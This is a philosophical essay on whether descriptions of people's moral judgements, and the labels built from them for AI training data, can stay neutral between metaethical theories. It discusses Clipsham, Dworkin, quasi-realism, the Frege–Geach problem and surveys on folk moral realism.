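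Williamson's other argument still applies, because facts about minds can be unclear too. Maya may half believe her answer, or two researchers may disagree about whether she was sincere. Weatherson's account of science suggests a way to handle this. Engineers who need to know the density of some concrete use a machine and accept its reading. Other people calibrate the machine, and auditors check their work. The engineers agree on their evidence because they have agreed on a procedure, and questioning that procedure is a separate task. A research team can similarly decide in advance to count an answer as Maya's judgement if she passes a comprehension check and repeats the answer a week later.

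Agreement of this kind is only as good as the procedure that produces it. Weatherson concedes that a community that sets aside doubts about its methods runs a real risk of wasting its work on bad ones. He also suggests treating Evidence Neutrality as an ideal, and borrows an example from Williamson to show that such ideals can be useful. In the example, speakers do well to adjust their voices to the size of the room, even though they never know its exact size. A designer can likewise aim for records that no party to the dispute would reject, and mark the doubtful ones.

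### Are theories of moral judgement moral theories?

Clipsham (2012), in *Does Empirical Moral Psychology Rest on a Mistake?*, argues that we cannot say what moral judgements are without saying something about what is right or wrong, though many philosophers assume we can. To show this, Clipsham offers a test for whether a proposition has moral content. It does if believing it together with some other proposition that has moral content would lead a person to contradictory moral judgements about a particular situation, described without any moral information.

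The claim that being a lie and being morally impermissible are the same property has moral content, even though it looks like a definition. Nobody can combine it with the claim that lying is permissible without judging some lies to be both permissible and impermissible. The restriction on moral information keeps the test from counting non-moral claims as moral. If the description of a situation included the theory that people ought always to maximise pleasure, then "Betty enjoys chocolate ice cream more than vanilla" would conflict with "Betty ought to eat only vanilla", and a remark about Betty's tastes would count as a moral claim. Clipsham offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so a proposition that does not meet it may still be moral.

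Gibbard's theory is one of four that Clipsham examines. He takes it to mean that an act is wrong exactly when guilt and resentment over it would be rational. Suppose Ana reads her brother's diary, and it would be rational for her to feel guilty and for him to resent her. Someone who accepts Gibbard's theory but believes that reading a brother's diary is permissible would have to conclude both that Ana did wrong and that she did not. So the theory has moral content, although Gibbard meant it to be neutral.

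A supporter of Gibbard could object that the description of Ana's situation contained moral information, because on Gibbard's theory, anyone who grants that guilt and resentment are rational also grants that she did wrong. Clipsham would answer that rationality is separate from rightness, because two people can agree about which act is rational and still disagree about whether it is right. That is true of acts in general, but it is less obvious that two people could agree that guilt is rational and still disagree about whether the act was wrong, because guilt is a distinctively moral emotion.

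Clipsham's treatment of J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, is less convincing. Mackie thought that people who make moral judgements are claiming to describe objective properties. Clipsham imagines someone brought up in a racist culture who knows that a racist act is wrong but still feels approval of it. According to a crude subjectivism, her approval makes the act permissible. Mackie's view implies that approval could not make it permissible, and Clipsham takes this to contradict the subjectivist's moral advice. But someone can deny that approval makes an act permissible without judging that the act is impermissible.

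### The objections Clipsham answers

Clipsham considers the reply that all these theories are really anthropology. He agrees that a claim like "people in culture A decide what to do by making judgements with features X, Y and Z" has no moral content, even if the culture is the speaker's own. It implies nothing about whether that culture's morality is any good. He thinks philosophers take on moral commitments when they drop the reference to a culture and claim that moral judgements as such have those features.

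Another reply is that the theories must be neutral because they are compatible with many moral outlooks. Utilitarians and virtue ethicists, for instance, could both accept Gibbard's theory. Clipsham points out that both could also accept "abortion is permissible", which is clearly a moral claim.

The reply Clipsham takes most seriously is that moral claims have implications for action, whereas theories of moral judgement do not. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong but sees no reason to stop eating it seems confused, while someone who accepts Gibbard's theory may go on living exactly as before. Clipsham denies this contrast. Friedrich Nietzsche and Bernard Williams both gave accounts of morality and then denied that it should govern how people live. Clipsham thinks a person could, in the same way, coherently believe that eating meat is wrong and see no reason to stop.

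His concession about anthropology matters more to a designer than his answers do. The record of Maya and the other 99 is a claim about particular people, not about what Ana ought to have done. A person can accept it without contradiction whether they think reading diaries is permissible or monstrous. To get moral advice from it, they would have to add a moral assumption, such as that the majority is always right.

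The objection also gives a designer a reason to leave the word "wrong" unanalysed. Clipsham's argument is strongest against theories that say what it takes for an act to be wrong. A specification that replaced "Maya holds that it was wrong" with "Maya holds that guilt would be rational" would adopt one of those theories. So would a specification that turned a description of its procedure, such as "we collect answers that people repeat a week later", into a general claim that "moral judgements are answers that people repeat a week later".

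### Brandt, Stevenson and Dworkin

Philosophers were already arguing about this in 1950. C. L. Stevenson's emotivism, an early form of expressivism, held that almost anything that sways a person's attitude can serve as a reason in a moral argument. Richard Brandt objected that this was wrong about which reasons are relevant to morality. As Clipsham reports the exchange, Stevenson replied that he was only trying to "understand what goes on in ethics" and that this inquiry was itself "nonnormative".

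Suppose some of the 70 condemned Ana more readily after hearing that she was unpopular at school. Brandt would insist that her popularity has nothing to do with whether she did wrong. Stevenson could agree, and add that he was describing what influences people's judgements, not recommending it. This defence is sound as long as he only describes. A dataset can record that Ana's unpopularity influenced the answers, but a designer who treats it as a good reason to condemn her has taken a moral position.

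Ronald Dworkin rejected the distinction Stevenson relied on. In a 1996 article he argued that anyone who says that moral claims are neither true nor false is making a moral claim. On his view, someone who says there is no right answer about whether abortion is wicked is taking part in the argument about abortion. Orsi (2020) sets out the position Dworkin attacked, which Dworkin called external scepticism. An external sceptic holds that there is no objective ethical truth, that this conclusion does not depend on ethical premises, and usually also that it leaves ordinary moral controversies unaffected. Dworkin did not object in principle to internal sceptics, who openly start from a moral premise. An internal sceptic might argue that nothing is wrong unless God forbids it and that there is no God.

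*Working on the Inside* agrees with Dworkin that questions about the objectivity of morality are substantive moral questions, though usually very abstract ones. Lang (2010), in *How Far Can You Go With Quietism?*, thinks Dworkin was wrong to claim that expressivism defeats itself and wrong to be so incurious about moral metaphysics. McPherson (2008), in *Metaethics & the Autonomy of Morality*, looks for a way to accept part of Dworkin's point. According to Clipsham's summary, McPherson thinks a metaethical theory can be morally neutral if it explains why non-moral claims have no bearing on moral ones.

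The answer depends largely on how strict a neutrality the critics demand. According to Forcehimes (2020), in *On L. W. Sumner's "Normative ethics and metaethics"*, those who doubt that genuine metaethics is possible begin by requiring neutrality. Clipsham quotes Sumner's remark that declaring metaethics impossible "amounts simply to announcing how one plans to talk".

A designer does not have to wait for this dispute to be settled. Dworkin's argument concerns people who deny that moral questions have right answers, and recording that 70 people condemned Ana does not commit a designer to either view. However, his argument does rule out justifying the record on the grounds that nobody is really right about Ana. Designers who report the split for that reason have taken a position, and on Dworkin's view it is an ethical one.

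### Which judgements count as moral?

Dworkin assumed that people can recognise moral judgements, and doubted that anyone could usefully define morality. Clipsham likewise starts from an assumed list of moral words, such as "permissible" and "vicious". A research team needs something more definite, because people also call bad manners, broken religious rules and chess mistakes "wrong".

One approach is to define moral judgements by their form. A judgement is then moral if the person treats it as overriding, so that it outweighs their other aims, and as general, so that it applies to anyone in the same circumstances. R. M. Hare was the best-known defender of this approach. Another is to define moral judgements by their content, and count only those about matters such as harm and fairness. Philippa Foot thought that morality is connected by definition with "such things as justice and the common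 good". The psychologist Elliot Turiel, who studied how children distinguish moral rules from conventions, also defined moral rules largely by their content.

The choice can change a dataset considerably. In an invented example, researchers tell 100 people that Sam, whose religion forbids pork, ate it at a friend's dinner. They ask whether this was wrong, and 40 people say yes. The researchers then ask those 40 to explain why.

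| Explanation | People | Overriding and general? | About harm or fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs suffer, so nobody should ever eat pork | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Eating pork is unkind to pigs, but being polite to a host can matter more | 4 | No | Yes |
| God forbids everyone to eat pork, whatever the occasion | 12 | Yes | No |
| Members of Sam's religion must never eat pork, but other people may | 14 | Depends on what "general" means | No |

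If the designer keeps every answer, 40% of respondents think Sam did wrong. If the designer drops the objections that are not about harm or fairness and keeps the 60 people who said no, 14 of the remaining 74 object, or 19%. A test of form that requires a rule for all humanity keeps 22 objections and gives 27%. If "general" means only that the rule binds everyone in Sam's position, which is closer to what Hare meant, the test keeps 36 and gives 38%. All of these tests are hard to apply to the 60, most of whom have no objection to classify. A designer who relied strictly on content might instead drop the whole question as a religious one.

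The test of content excludes all 26 people who objected on religious grounds. This is troubling for a reason Clipsham gives in his criticism of Foot. He imagines an egoist who thinks that morality requires the strong to exploit the weak. On Foot's account the egoist is not making moral judgements, but it seems more accurate to say that they are making bad ones. Similarly, someone who thinks God forbids pork may be mistaken, but it does not follow that their objection is not a moral one. Clipsham adds that nobody could apply Foot's criterion without first deciding what justice and the common good are.

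He finds a similar difficulty in psychology. Shaun Nichols used Turiel's research to support an emotion-based theory of moral judgement, but Clipsham argues that the research rests on moral assumptions that Nichols's opponents would reject. A later article with the same title, *Does empirical moral psychology rest on a mistake?* (2014), argues that assumptions made before any experiment largely determine the outcome of such debates.

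The test of form is too permissive. A man who refuses to step on cracks in the pavement, and thinks that nobody else should either, might pass it. *Saving Morality* (2012) argues against counting a policy as moral merely because someone follows it sincerely and consistently. It proposes adding a "Realism constraint" on how a person's expectations about following a rule relate to what actually happens when people follow it. This might exclude the man who avoids cracks. But to apply it to the 12 people who think God forbids pork to everyone, a designer would have to decide what the consequences of eating pork really are, which believers and atheists will disagree about.

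A test based on a judgement's form can also exclude too much. Nietzsche and Williams thought that moral considerations need not settle how to live, so a strict test that counts a judgement as moral only if the person treats it as overriding would exclude nearly all of theirs.

The choice between defining moral judgements by their form and by their content is also not entirely separate from metaethics. Hare thought that moral judgements are a kind of prescription, which made it natural for him to define them by their form. Foot's attention to content was part of her opposition to theories like his. A realist can still adopt Hare's test, and an expressivist can adopt Foot's.

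A designer can avoid some of this by keeping all 40 objections and recording the explanation, scope and weight that each person gave. Anyone who wants only the judgements about harm can then select them openly. But the researchers also had to choose which cases to ask about, and leaving out questions about food, dress and worship would apply a test of content before anyone answered.

A description of moral judgements can be neutral only in the dispute about what moral judgements are. Supporters of all five metaethical camps can accept a record of what particular people judged, provided that they accept how it was collected and that it includes no analysis of what "wrong" means. But the designer cannot be neutral about what belongs in the record. A believer who thinks that eating pork is a moral matter and a psychologist who calls it a religious convention would build different datasets, and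 the designer has to choose between them or explain why the record includes both kinds of answer.

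## Do words such as "true", "correct" and "mistaken" commit a target to realism?

Engineers can hardly train a system without saying that a label is correct, a model is accurate, or a rater made a mistake. If the diary case is labelled "wrong" and the model answers "not wrong", the training software counts an error. Such language sounds like talk about moral facts, so a designer who described Maya without assuming realism might seem to assume it as soon as training begins.

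These words often have nothing to do with morality. Björnsson, in *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions*, observes that to call something correct is to say that it conforms to a relevant standard, which depends on the kind of thing it is. A chess move is correct if it follows the rules, and a map is correct if it matches the terrain. Likewise, a label can be correct because it matches Maya's answer, and a model can be accurate because its predictions match the labels. Even an error theorist can accept that the label is correct and the model accurate in these senses.

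Staying neutral is harder when someone says that the label "wrong" is correct because Ana did wrong, or that Tom, one of the 30 who said no, is mistaken about her. Realists can say such things without trouble, but whether expressivists can depends on what "true" means.

### What does "true" add?

Minimalism about truth is the view that calling a statement true adds nothing beyond asserting it. Philosophers usually state the idea with a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* calls the equivalence schema:

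"p" is true if and only if p.

If we replace p with a sentence about Ana, we get '"Ana did wrong" is true if and only if Ana did wrong'. Anyone who accepts one side has to accept the other. The word "true" is still useful because it lets people endorse statements without repeating them, as in "everything Maya said about Ana is true".

Most philosophers accept ordinary instances of the schema. Minimalists also think there is nothing more to truth than this, and they take the instances as basic. Their opponents think truth has a nature, such as correspondence between a statement and the world, which explains why the instances hold. Minimalism is contested even as a theory of truth in general. Button argues in *The weight of truth* that treating the formula as a schema at all raises difficulties, and that these difficulties defeat minimalism.

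Some expressivists extend this treatment to other words that sound realist. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, sets out the further principles they adopt:

- a sentence expresses a belief if and only if it is the kind of sentence that can be true or false;
- a thing has a property if and only if a sentence saying that it does is true;
- a sentence represents a thing as being a certain way if and only if the sentence is true on condition that the thing is that way.

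With these principles, an expressivist who accepts that Ana did wrong can also say that Maya believes she did, that Maya's belief is true, and that Ana's act had the property of being wrong.

### How an expressivist can call Tom mistaken

Blackburn and Gibbard use minimalism in this way as part of quasi-realism, which keeps realist ways of talking without the metaphysics. They also need to explain what people are doing when they talk about moral error. *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) gives readings that an expressivist might adopt, and the table applies them to the diary.

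| What people say | What an expressivist may take it to express |
|---|---|
| People can be mistaken about whether reading a diary is wrong | Approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval in response to new information |
| If one person thinks it wrong and another thinks it right, at least one is mistaken | Disapproval of one person approving and another disapproving of the same thing in response to the same facts |
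| It would still have been wrong if we had not thought so | Disapproval of reading diaries even in circumstances where we do not disapprove of it |

Minimalism also explains why Maya will not say that she and Tom are both right. By the schema, calling Tom's answer true means saying that Ana did not do wrong, and Maya cannot consistently say that while condemning what Ana did. When she says "Tom is mistaken", she is condemning Ana again and disagreeing with Tom.

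The claim that reading diaries would be wrong whatever we thought sounds the most realist of the three. Björnsson explains how an expressivist can accept it. Suppose Maya imagines having no objection to reading diaries. She condemns Ana on the grounds that a diary is private and that Ana's brother trusted her. Maya's own disapproval is not one of these grounds, so imagining herself without it does not change them, and she still condemns Ana.

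Streumer admits that students often find quasi-realist readings counterintuitive at first, and they have some reason to. Mark van Roojen has pointed out that if calling something right expresses approval, then saying "it is right to be willing to revise one's disapproval" expresses the same attitude as the one in the first row of the table. Yet a person who says "I may be mistaken about Ana" seems to be admitting something about herself, not recommending open-mindedness. Expressivists may need a better reading, but a designer does not have to find one, since it is enough that leading expressivists accept the sentence.

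Relativists may also be able to accept such sentences. Streumer considers the view that "wrong" stands for the property of being disapproved of by whoever is assessing the judgement. On this view, Maya and Tom each call the other's answer false when they assess it, so neither says that both are right. Streumer argues that if quasi-realist moves work for expressivists, they also work for relativists of this kind.

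### If everyone can say the same things, what is left to dispute?

If quasi-realism succeeds, expressivists can say that Maya's belief is true and that its truth does not depend on what anyone thinks. It is then hard to find a sentence that realists assert and expressivists deny. James Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004, because the undemanding reading of "true" spreads to every other word that people use to state the difference.

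Akhlaghi points out that many minimalist expressivists do not think a robust sense of "true" is intelligible, so they cannot accept the obvious answer that realists use the word in that sense and expressivists use it in a thin one.

Dreier looked for the difference between realists and expressivists in how they explain moral thought. According to Golub's summary in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists appeal to moral facts and properties when they explain what it is to have a moral belief, while expressivists appeal to desire-like attitudes. A realist will say that Maya's state of mind is a judgement that Ana did wrong because it is about wrongness, while Gibbard will say that it is such a judgement because of the norms or plans Maya accepts. This difference is real, but it does not classify everyone correctly. Error theorists are not expressivists, yet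 they believe in no moral facts that they could appeal to. Some realists also object that they disagree with expressivists about what exists, not about where moral thoughts get their content.

Another proposal relies on direction of fit, which Björnsson and McPherson illustrate in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* with Elizabeth Anscombe's analogy. A shopper is supposed to fill the cart to match a list, while a detective following the shopper is supposed to make a list that matches the cart. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's, and an expressivist would naturally say that Maya's judgement is like the shopper's. But Björnsson argues that a successful quasi-realist will also say that moral judgements have to match the moral facts, which makes them sound like the detective's list too.

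Björnsson's own solution is to set truth aside and ask what people are trying to get right when they judge. Any activity with a goal has its own standard of success. If Jill wants to hurt Joe and does so by calling him a loser, she has succeeded by the standard of that attempt. Björnsson calls a judgement internally correct if it achieves what the person was trying to do in making it. He then defines absolutism about a concept C as the view that, for any object A and any two acts of judging whether A is C, if concluding that A is C would be internally correct in one, it would be internally correct in the other.

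Absolutism holds for being the capital of Belgium, because if I succeed by concluding that Brussels is the capital, anyone else who concludes this will too. It fails for being tasty, at least as people usually judge it, because one person can succeed by concluding that Marmite is tasty when another would not. We can still describe both as trying to find out whether Marmite is tasty, so the shared wording does not show that they are asking the same question.

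On a realist view, Maya and Tom are like two people asking the same question about Brussels. On the expressivist views that Björnsson discusses, each applies the criteria he or she ultimately relies on, and these may differ even though each calls the other mistaken. He thinks the difference matters because people can pool their answers only if they are trying to answer the same question. It would also matter for the diary data, since statistical models that assume one correct label treat the 100 verdicts as attempts at a single answer.

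This way of drawing the line puts relativists whose standards vary from person to person with the expressivists, and relativists whose standard is widely shared close to the absolutists, so it does not separate cognitivists from non-cognitivists. Björnsson also worries about his own proposal, because people's criteria may conflict so much that nothing settles what they are trying to get right. In that case, saying that everyone has the same goal could be a political move, made to help people cooperate. He suggests that absolutists should then claim only that a disinterested explanation would attribute the same goal to everyone.

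Akhlaghi argues that no line between realism and expressivism will satisfy both sides if one adopts minimalism about truth and the other does not. Only a distinction between robust and thin truth would let each side keep its own understanding of truth, and minimalists reject that distinction. Proposals that avoid the word "true", such as Dreier's, leave out something that certain realists consider essential. This is a good argument that some realists and some expressivists will never agree on a line, but it does not show that there is no difference between them. Akhlaghi also allows that a line might be adequate even if one side rejects it. In *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), Dreier stops looking for a single correct distinction and allows that different ones suit different purposes. Björnsson's distinction is probably the most useful for a designer who has to decide whether to pool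 verdicts.

### Using these words in a specification

Creeping minimalism is useful to a designer, though it is awkward for philosophers. If realists and expressivists can accept the same sentences, a specification can call moral statements "true" without taking a side between them. The safest course is to give the schema and say nothing further about what truth is. Adding that there is nothing more to truth would endorse minimalism, which correspondence theorists reject, and even the phrase "in the thin sense, not the robust one" implies that there is a robust sense.

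The thin sense of "true" is neutral in metaethics but not in ethics. By the schema, a designer who says it is true that Ana did wrong is saying that Ana did wrong, and both Tom and an error theorist will disagree. If the team means only to report the data, it should write that the label matches the majority verdict and that Tom's answer does not. It can reserve "mistaken" for cases where Tom misread the question or clicked the wrong button.

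Nobody can infer a theory of what moral judgements are from a target written only in these words. Suppose a model learns to say that reading other people's diaries is wrong, that this is true, and that it would be true even if everyone approved. Its developers cannot conclude that the people who supplied the data were realists, because quasi-realists would have said the same things. To commit the target to a theory, the developers would have to add a statement of what its ethical words mean, and some developers do comment on this.

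### The Frege–Geach problem

So far expressivists have needed to explain what it is to say that something is wrong. They also have to explain sentences that contain the word "wrong" without calling anything wrong. Peter Geach pressed this difficulty in 1965, drawing on a point from Gottlob Frege, and John Searle raised a version of it independently. An argument close to Geach's own example goes like this:

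1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. According to a simple expressivism, someone who asserts the first premise expresses disapproval of lying, and that is all "lying is wrong" means. But the same words come after "if" in the second premise, which a person can accept without disapproving of lying. So the words seem to change meaning between the premises, which would make the argument invalid, like one that confuses a river bank with a bank that lends money. Realists avoid this problem because they think the words have the same content in both places, whether or not the speaker asserts it.

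Streumer, citing Dreier (1996), notes that minimalism does not remove the difficulty. Suppose people start to greet Bob by saying "Bob is hello". They could declare that the sentence can be true and that it expresses a belief, but we would still have no idea what someone thinks when they accept "if Bob is hello, the meeting has started".

Blackburn's 1984 answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-cognitivism, is that the second premise expresses an attitude to other attitudes. Someone who accepts it approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of getting one's brother to lie. If they accept both premises but don't disapprove of getting the brother to lie, they have what Blackburn calls a "fractured sensibility". But this may be the wrong kind of fault, because someone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion seems to contradict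 themselves, while someone who approves of patience but is impatient only falls short of their own ideals.

Mark Schroeder made the objection more precise. In the clearest cases of inconsistency, a person has the same attitude to two things that cannot both be true, such as believing that it is raining and believing that it is not. Expressivists often rely instead on a clash between different attitudes to the same thing, such as disapproving of lying and tolerating it. Philosophers still disagree about whether expressivists can treat this second kind of clash as basic or must explain it.

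### What verdicts on single acts leave out

A designer does not have to solve the Frege–Geach problem, but it draws attention to a gap in many possible datasets. Suppose a team collects only verdicts on single acts, and two respondents, Maya and Noor, are both undecided about whether lying is wrong and whether getting your brother to lie is wrong. Their records are identical. But Maya accepts that if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong, while Noor thinks that responsibility for a lie may rest with the person who tells it. If both became convinced that lying is wrong, Maya would have to condemn getting her brother to lie or give up the conditional, whereas Noor could remain undecided about it. A system trained on the verdicts alone would have no data from which to learn this difference, although it would need it to extend their judgements to new cases.

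Negation causes a related problem for expressivists. "Noor does not judge that lying is wrong" is true if she thinks lying is acceptable, but also if she is undecided or has never considered the matter. Expressivists have to explain how thinking that lying is not wrong differs from having no view. Björnsson suggests that a person who accepts "lying is not wrong" has done something to stop disapproval of lying from governing them, which an undecided person has not. A dataset that records only whether a respondent condemned the act does not distinguish these two people.

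Uncertainty can disappear in the same way. A result of 70 to 30 might come from 100 people who were all sure of their answers, or from 100 people who all had doubts. Asking how wrong the act was doesn't measure uncertainty either, because a person can be certain that jumping a queue is slightly wrong and very unsure whether eating meat is seriously wrong.

### Recording combinations

A neutral remedy is to record which moral sentences people accept together, without saying why those sentences fit or clash. For example, people with a definite view on both lying and getting your brother to lie could judge both wrong, neither wrong, only lying wrong, or only getting your brother to lie wrong.

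| Lying | Getting your brother to lie | Which premise excludes this combination |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither |
| Wrong | Not wrong | The conditional |
| Not wrong | Wrong | "Lying is wrong" |
| Not wrong | Not wrong | "Lying is wrong" |

Someone who accepts both premises has excluded every combination except the first, in which getting your brother to lie is wrong. That is the conclusion of Geach's argument, and we can derive it without saying what kind of state judging something wrong is. A realist can treat the four rows as ways the moral facts might be, and an expressivist can treat them as ways of making up one's mind about both acts. Gibbard's theory has a similar structure, since he represents a moral judgement by the combinations of facts and norms that it rules out.

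The table also distinguishes the answers that single verdicts could not. A person who thinks lying is acceptable excludes the first two rows, while someone who is completely undecided excludes none. Respondents who are partly confident can divide 100 points among the rows. Suppose Maya puts 50 points on the first row and 50 on the last, and Noor puts 25 on each of the four. Asked about the acts separately, both would report 50% confidence that each is wrong. But if both became certain that lying is wrong and kept the same proportions among the remaining rows, Maya would also be certain that getting her brother to lie is wrong, and Noor would still be 50% confident. Expressivists need to explain what moral confidence is, but they can accept a record of how people divided the points.

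A team could collect such data by asking people to accept, reject or leave open each sentence, then showing them their answers together and asking whether they stand by the whole set. The conditional needs care because it excludes only one row in the table, but in ordinary speech "if" often suggests a closer connection. Björnsson suggests that to accept a conditional is to accept its second part while supposing the first, so the team might also ask, "Suppose lying is wrong. Would it then be wrong to get your brother to lie?"

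With this method, a team can ask about only a few groups of closely related sentences, because the number of combinations doubles with each added sentence. Ten sentences produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 produce more than a million. Some respondents will also accept both premises, reject the conclusion and stand by all three answers. Realists and expressivists can agree that something has gone wrong, though they explain it differently. The team should keep the answers as given and mark the conflict, because neither the record nor logic shows which answer the person should change.

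## Do ordinary people mean their moral judgements as claims of objective fact?

The people who gave verdicts about Ana may have their own views about what a moral judgement is. Suppose Maya meant that reading the diary was objectively wrong, that is, wrong no matter what anyone thinks of it. Then the minimal description, that she sincerely holds it to be morally wrong, leaves out part of what she meant. If she didn't mean that, a designer who describes her as stating an objective fact attributes to her a theory she does not hold. Philosophers have mostly assumed that ordinary people are realists, and some have argued that realism should therefore be presumed true unless shown otherwise. Since about 2000, psychologists have been testing whether ordinary people are in fact realists.

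### Is someone who disagrees with you mistaken?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, thought it useless to ask people outright whether they were objectivists, because people could understand the question in too many ways, so they asked about disagreement instead. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated how strongly they agreed with 26 statements about ethics, social conventions, taste and plain fact, and said whether each was true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then chose five statements on which the student had a strong view, two of them ethical, and told the student that an earlier participant sharply disagreed. Students could conclude that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither person was mistaken, or that they themselves might be mistaken.

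Goodwin and Darley combined the answers into a score from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they called a statement true or false and said the other person was mistaken, and 1 if they called it an opinion and said neither person had to be mistaken. Statements of fact averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. In a second experiment, with 76 people, Goodwin and Darley replaced the question about truth and opinion with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?" Of the 152 responses to ethical disagreements, 107 got the top score, and ethical statements scored about as high as statements of fact.

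These averages cover only statements on which the students had strong views, and students with stronger ethical views tended to give more objectivist answers, so the averages may make the students look more realist than they were. The answers also varied widely between issues. In the first experiment, 61% called it true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad, but only 8% called a statement permitting assisted death true. Nearly everyone agreed that it is good to give a large part of one's income to charity anonymously, but only 36% called this true. In the second experiment, 9 of the 76 participants gave the same answer about all eight ethical statements.

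Later researchers found the same variation within individuals. *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (Pölzler, 2016) describes experiments by Wright and colleagues in which 34 of 47 participants in one, and all 63 in another, treated some moral issues as objective and others as not objective. Confusion could produce this pattern, but participants' written explanations often roughly matched the positions they had chosen. Wright and colleagues suggest that people treat a wrong as more objective the more firmly they think it should be prohibited.

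### What an answer about disagreement can show

Pölzler objects that the early researchers misread many of these answers. Goodwin and Darley told students that another participant in the same study disagreed with them, so the students probably imagined someone from their own culture. A cultural relativist, who thinks that a culture's majority view settles what is wrong there, would then agree with a realist that one of the two is mistaken. To tell relativists from realists, a researcher has to ask about people whose cultures disagree. Shaun Nichols did this in five experiments published in 2004, using John and Fred, who come from different cultures and argue about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. After Nichols excluded people who were relativists about ordinary physical facts, between 22% and 43% of the remaining participants chose the relativist answer, so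 most still sided with John or Fred.

The table shows which theories fit each answer. Pölzler understands truth as correspondence with the facts, so he does not include the entries for quasi-realism.

| Answer about two people who disagree | Views that fit the answer |
|---|---|
| One is right, and they share a culture | Realism, cultural relativism, quasi-realism |
| One is right, and each agrees with their own culture's majority | Realism, quasi-realism |
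| Both are right, and they share a culture | Subjectivism, if each person's own view makes their judgement true |
| Both are wrong | Error theory |
| Neither is right or wrong | Traditional non-cognitivism |

No answer in the table fits only realism, because a quasi-realist who condemns Ana can also call anyone who disagrees mistaken. Maya might also call them mistaken without holding any metaethical theory.

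The question about truth and opinion has a similar weakness. Pölzler points out that subjectivists can call moral statements true, so at best the question separates cognitivists from non-cognitivists. Goodwin and Darley's figures suggest that their students didn't take "true" to mean "true whatever anyone thinks". On average, 55% called a social convention true, compared with 37% for an ethical statement. Hardly anyone thinks traffic rules would hold if nobody had adopted them, yet two statements about traffic rules scored 80% or more.

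### Explaining the question first

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to prevent such misunderstandings by teaching participants the relevant distinctions. They explained how a moral claim, such as "eating meat is morally wrong", differs from a claim about the nature of morality, tested whether participants had understood, and repeated the explanation for those who had not. Participants chose between six theories of morality in plain language, and between metaphors for moral facts, such as discoveries, divine commandments and cultural inventions. They also compared morality to fields such as science, religion or taste. They interpreted disagreements, both in general and about up to ten sentences that they themselves had classified as moral. Anyone who said that one party was right then considered a disagreement between people from different cultures and, if they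 gave the same answer, one between people to whom God had given different commands.

Pölzler and Wright surveyed 172 people, some online and some at the College of Charleston, and excluded 55 for reasons such as failing attention checks, rushing or copying explanations from websites. Among the remaining 117, 77% of responses to the general questions and 89% of responses about specific sentences were anti-realist. Half the participants were consistently anti-realist and none was consistently realist. For specific sentences, the most common position was that individuals' own moral beliefs make moral judgements true (42%), followed by cultural relativism (24%). These two figures are approximate because the published breakdown adds up to more than 100%. Pölzler and Wright conclude that most people deny objective moral truth but switch between kinds of anti-realism.

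Their most useful result for a designer may come from scoring the same answers in the older way. When they counted everyone who said "one is right" about people from the same culture as a realist, the realist share of answers about specific sentences rose from 11% to 40%. Some of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from how researchers classify answers.

There are also reasons to doubt the 89% figure. Four of the six theories were anti-realist, so someone choosing at random would give an anti-realist answer 67% of the time, and the figure for that task was 68%. People were not choosing at random, since some theories got far more support than others, but the similarity shows how much the list of options matters. Only 7% chose individual subjectivism when they read it as a theory, while 47% gave the answer that counts as individual subjectivism when they interpreted a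 disagreement in general terms. Many participants also struggled with the distinctions. Only 35% of the students and 69% of the online participants classified all 14 practice sentences correctly the first time, though most then corrected their mistakes. The specific sentences included nothing as extreme as murder or rape, which might have drawn more realist answers.

In a pilot study, Pölzler and Wright tried to find out what people mean by moral truth, but the participants' explanations showed serious misunderstandings. In the main study, they therefore only nudged participants towards thinking of truth as correspondence with facts.

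A realist can also reply that people's theories about morality are irrelevant. David Brink was interested in what moral thought and practice presuppose, and a person can presuppose something without being able to state it. He wrote that his appeal to common sense was "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". Pölzler and Wright answer that people may have no definite view about objectivity until someone makes them reflect. That is plausible for such an abstract question, but it weakens the case for using these surveys to interpret earlier judgements. If Maya formed her view of objectivity during a 45-minute survey, it was not part of what she meant when she condemned Ana.

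### Objective, universal or widely agreed?

People can easily confuse the claim that a moral truth is objective with the claim that it applies to everyone. Goodwin and Darley distinguish the two in a footnote. Someone could think it objectively true that right and wrong vary between cultures, or think that moral standards come from human minds but apply to every culture. Nichols and Trisha Folds-Bennett did not clearly separate the two claims in a 2003 study of children aged four to six. They asked whether grapes are yummy "for some people" or "for real", and asked similar questions about whether it is good for one monkey to help another. Pölzler notes that "for some people" could mean that some people's attitudes make the claim true, that the claim applies only to some people, or that only some people accept it.

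In *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measure*, a statistical analysis of adults' answers to 20 ethical items found three separate ways of regarding moral truth: as independent, universal or divine. People who regarded it as universal tended to be more punitive towards those who break norms, while people who regarded it as independent tended to be less so, a difference that a single score for "objectivism" would hide.

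*Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Goodwin and Darley (2012) in which people also gave more objectivist answers about a moral issue when they thought, or were told, that more of their society agreed about it. Perhaps they treated agreement as evidence of an objective truth. Moss and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people use objectivist answers to signal that they will not tolerate disagreement. In their experiments, participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic, and objectivists as more serious about morality. When asked to give the answers that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, participants changed their metaethical answers accordingly. But in the last study, their answers did not change when they were only told that such a person would evaluate them. So people know how to use these answers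 to make an impression, but it is unclear how often they do so in a survey.

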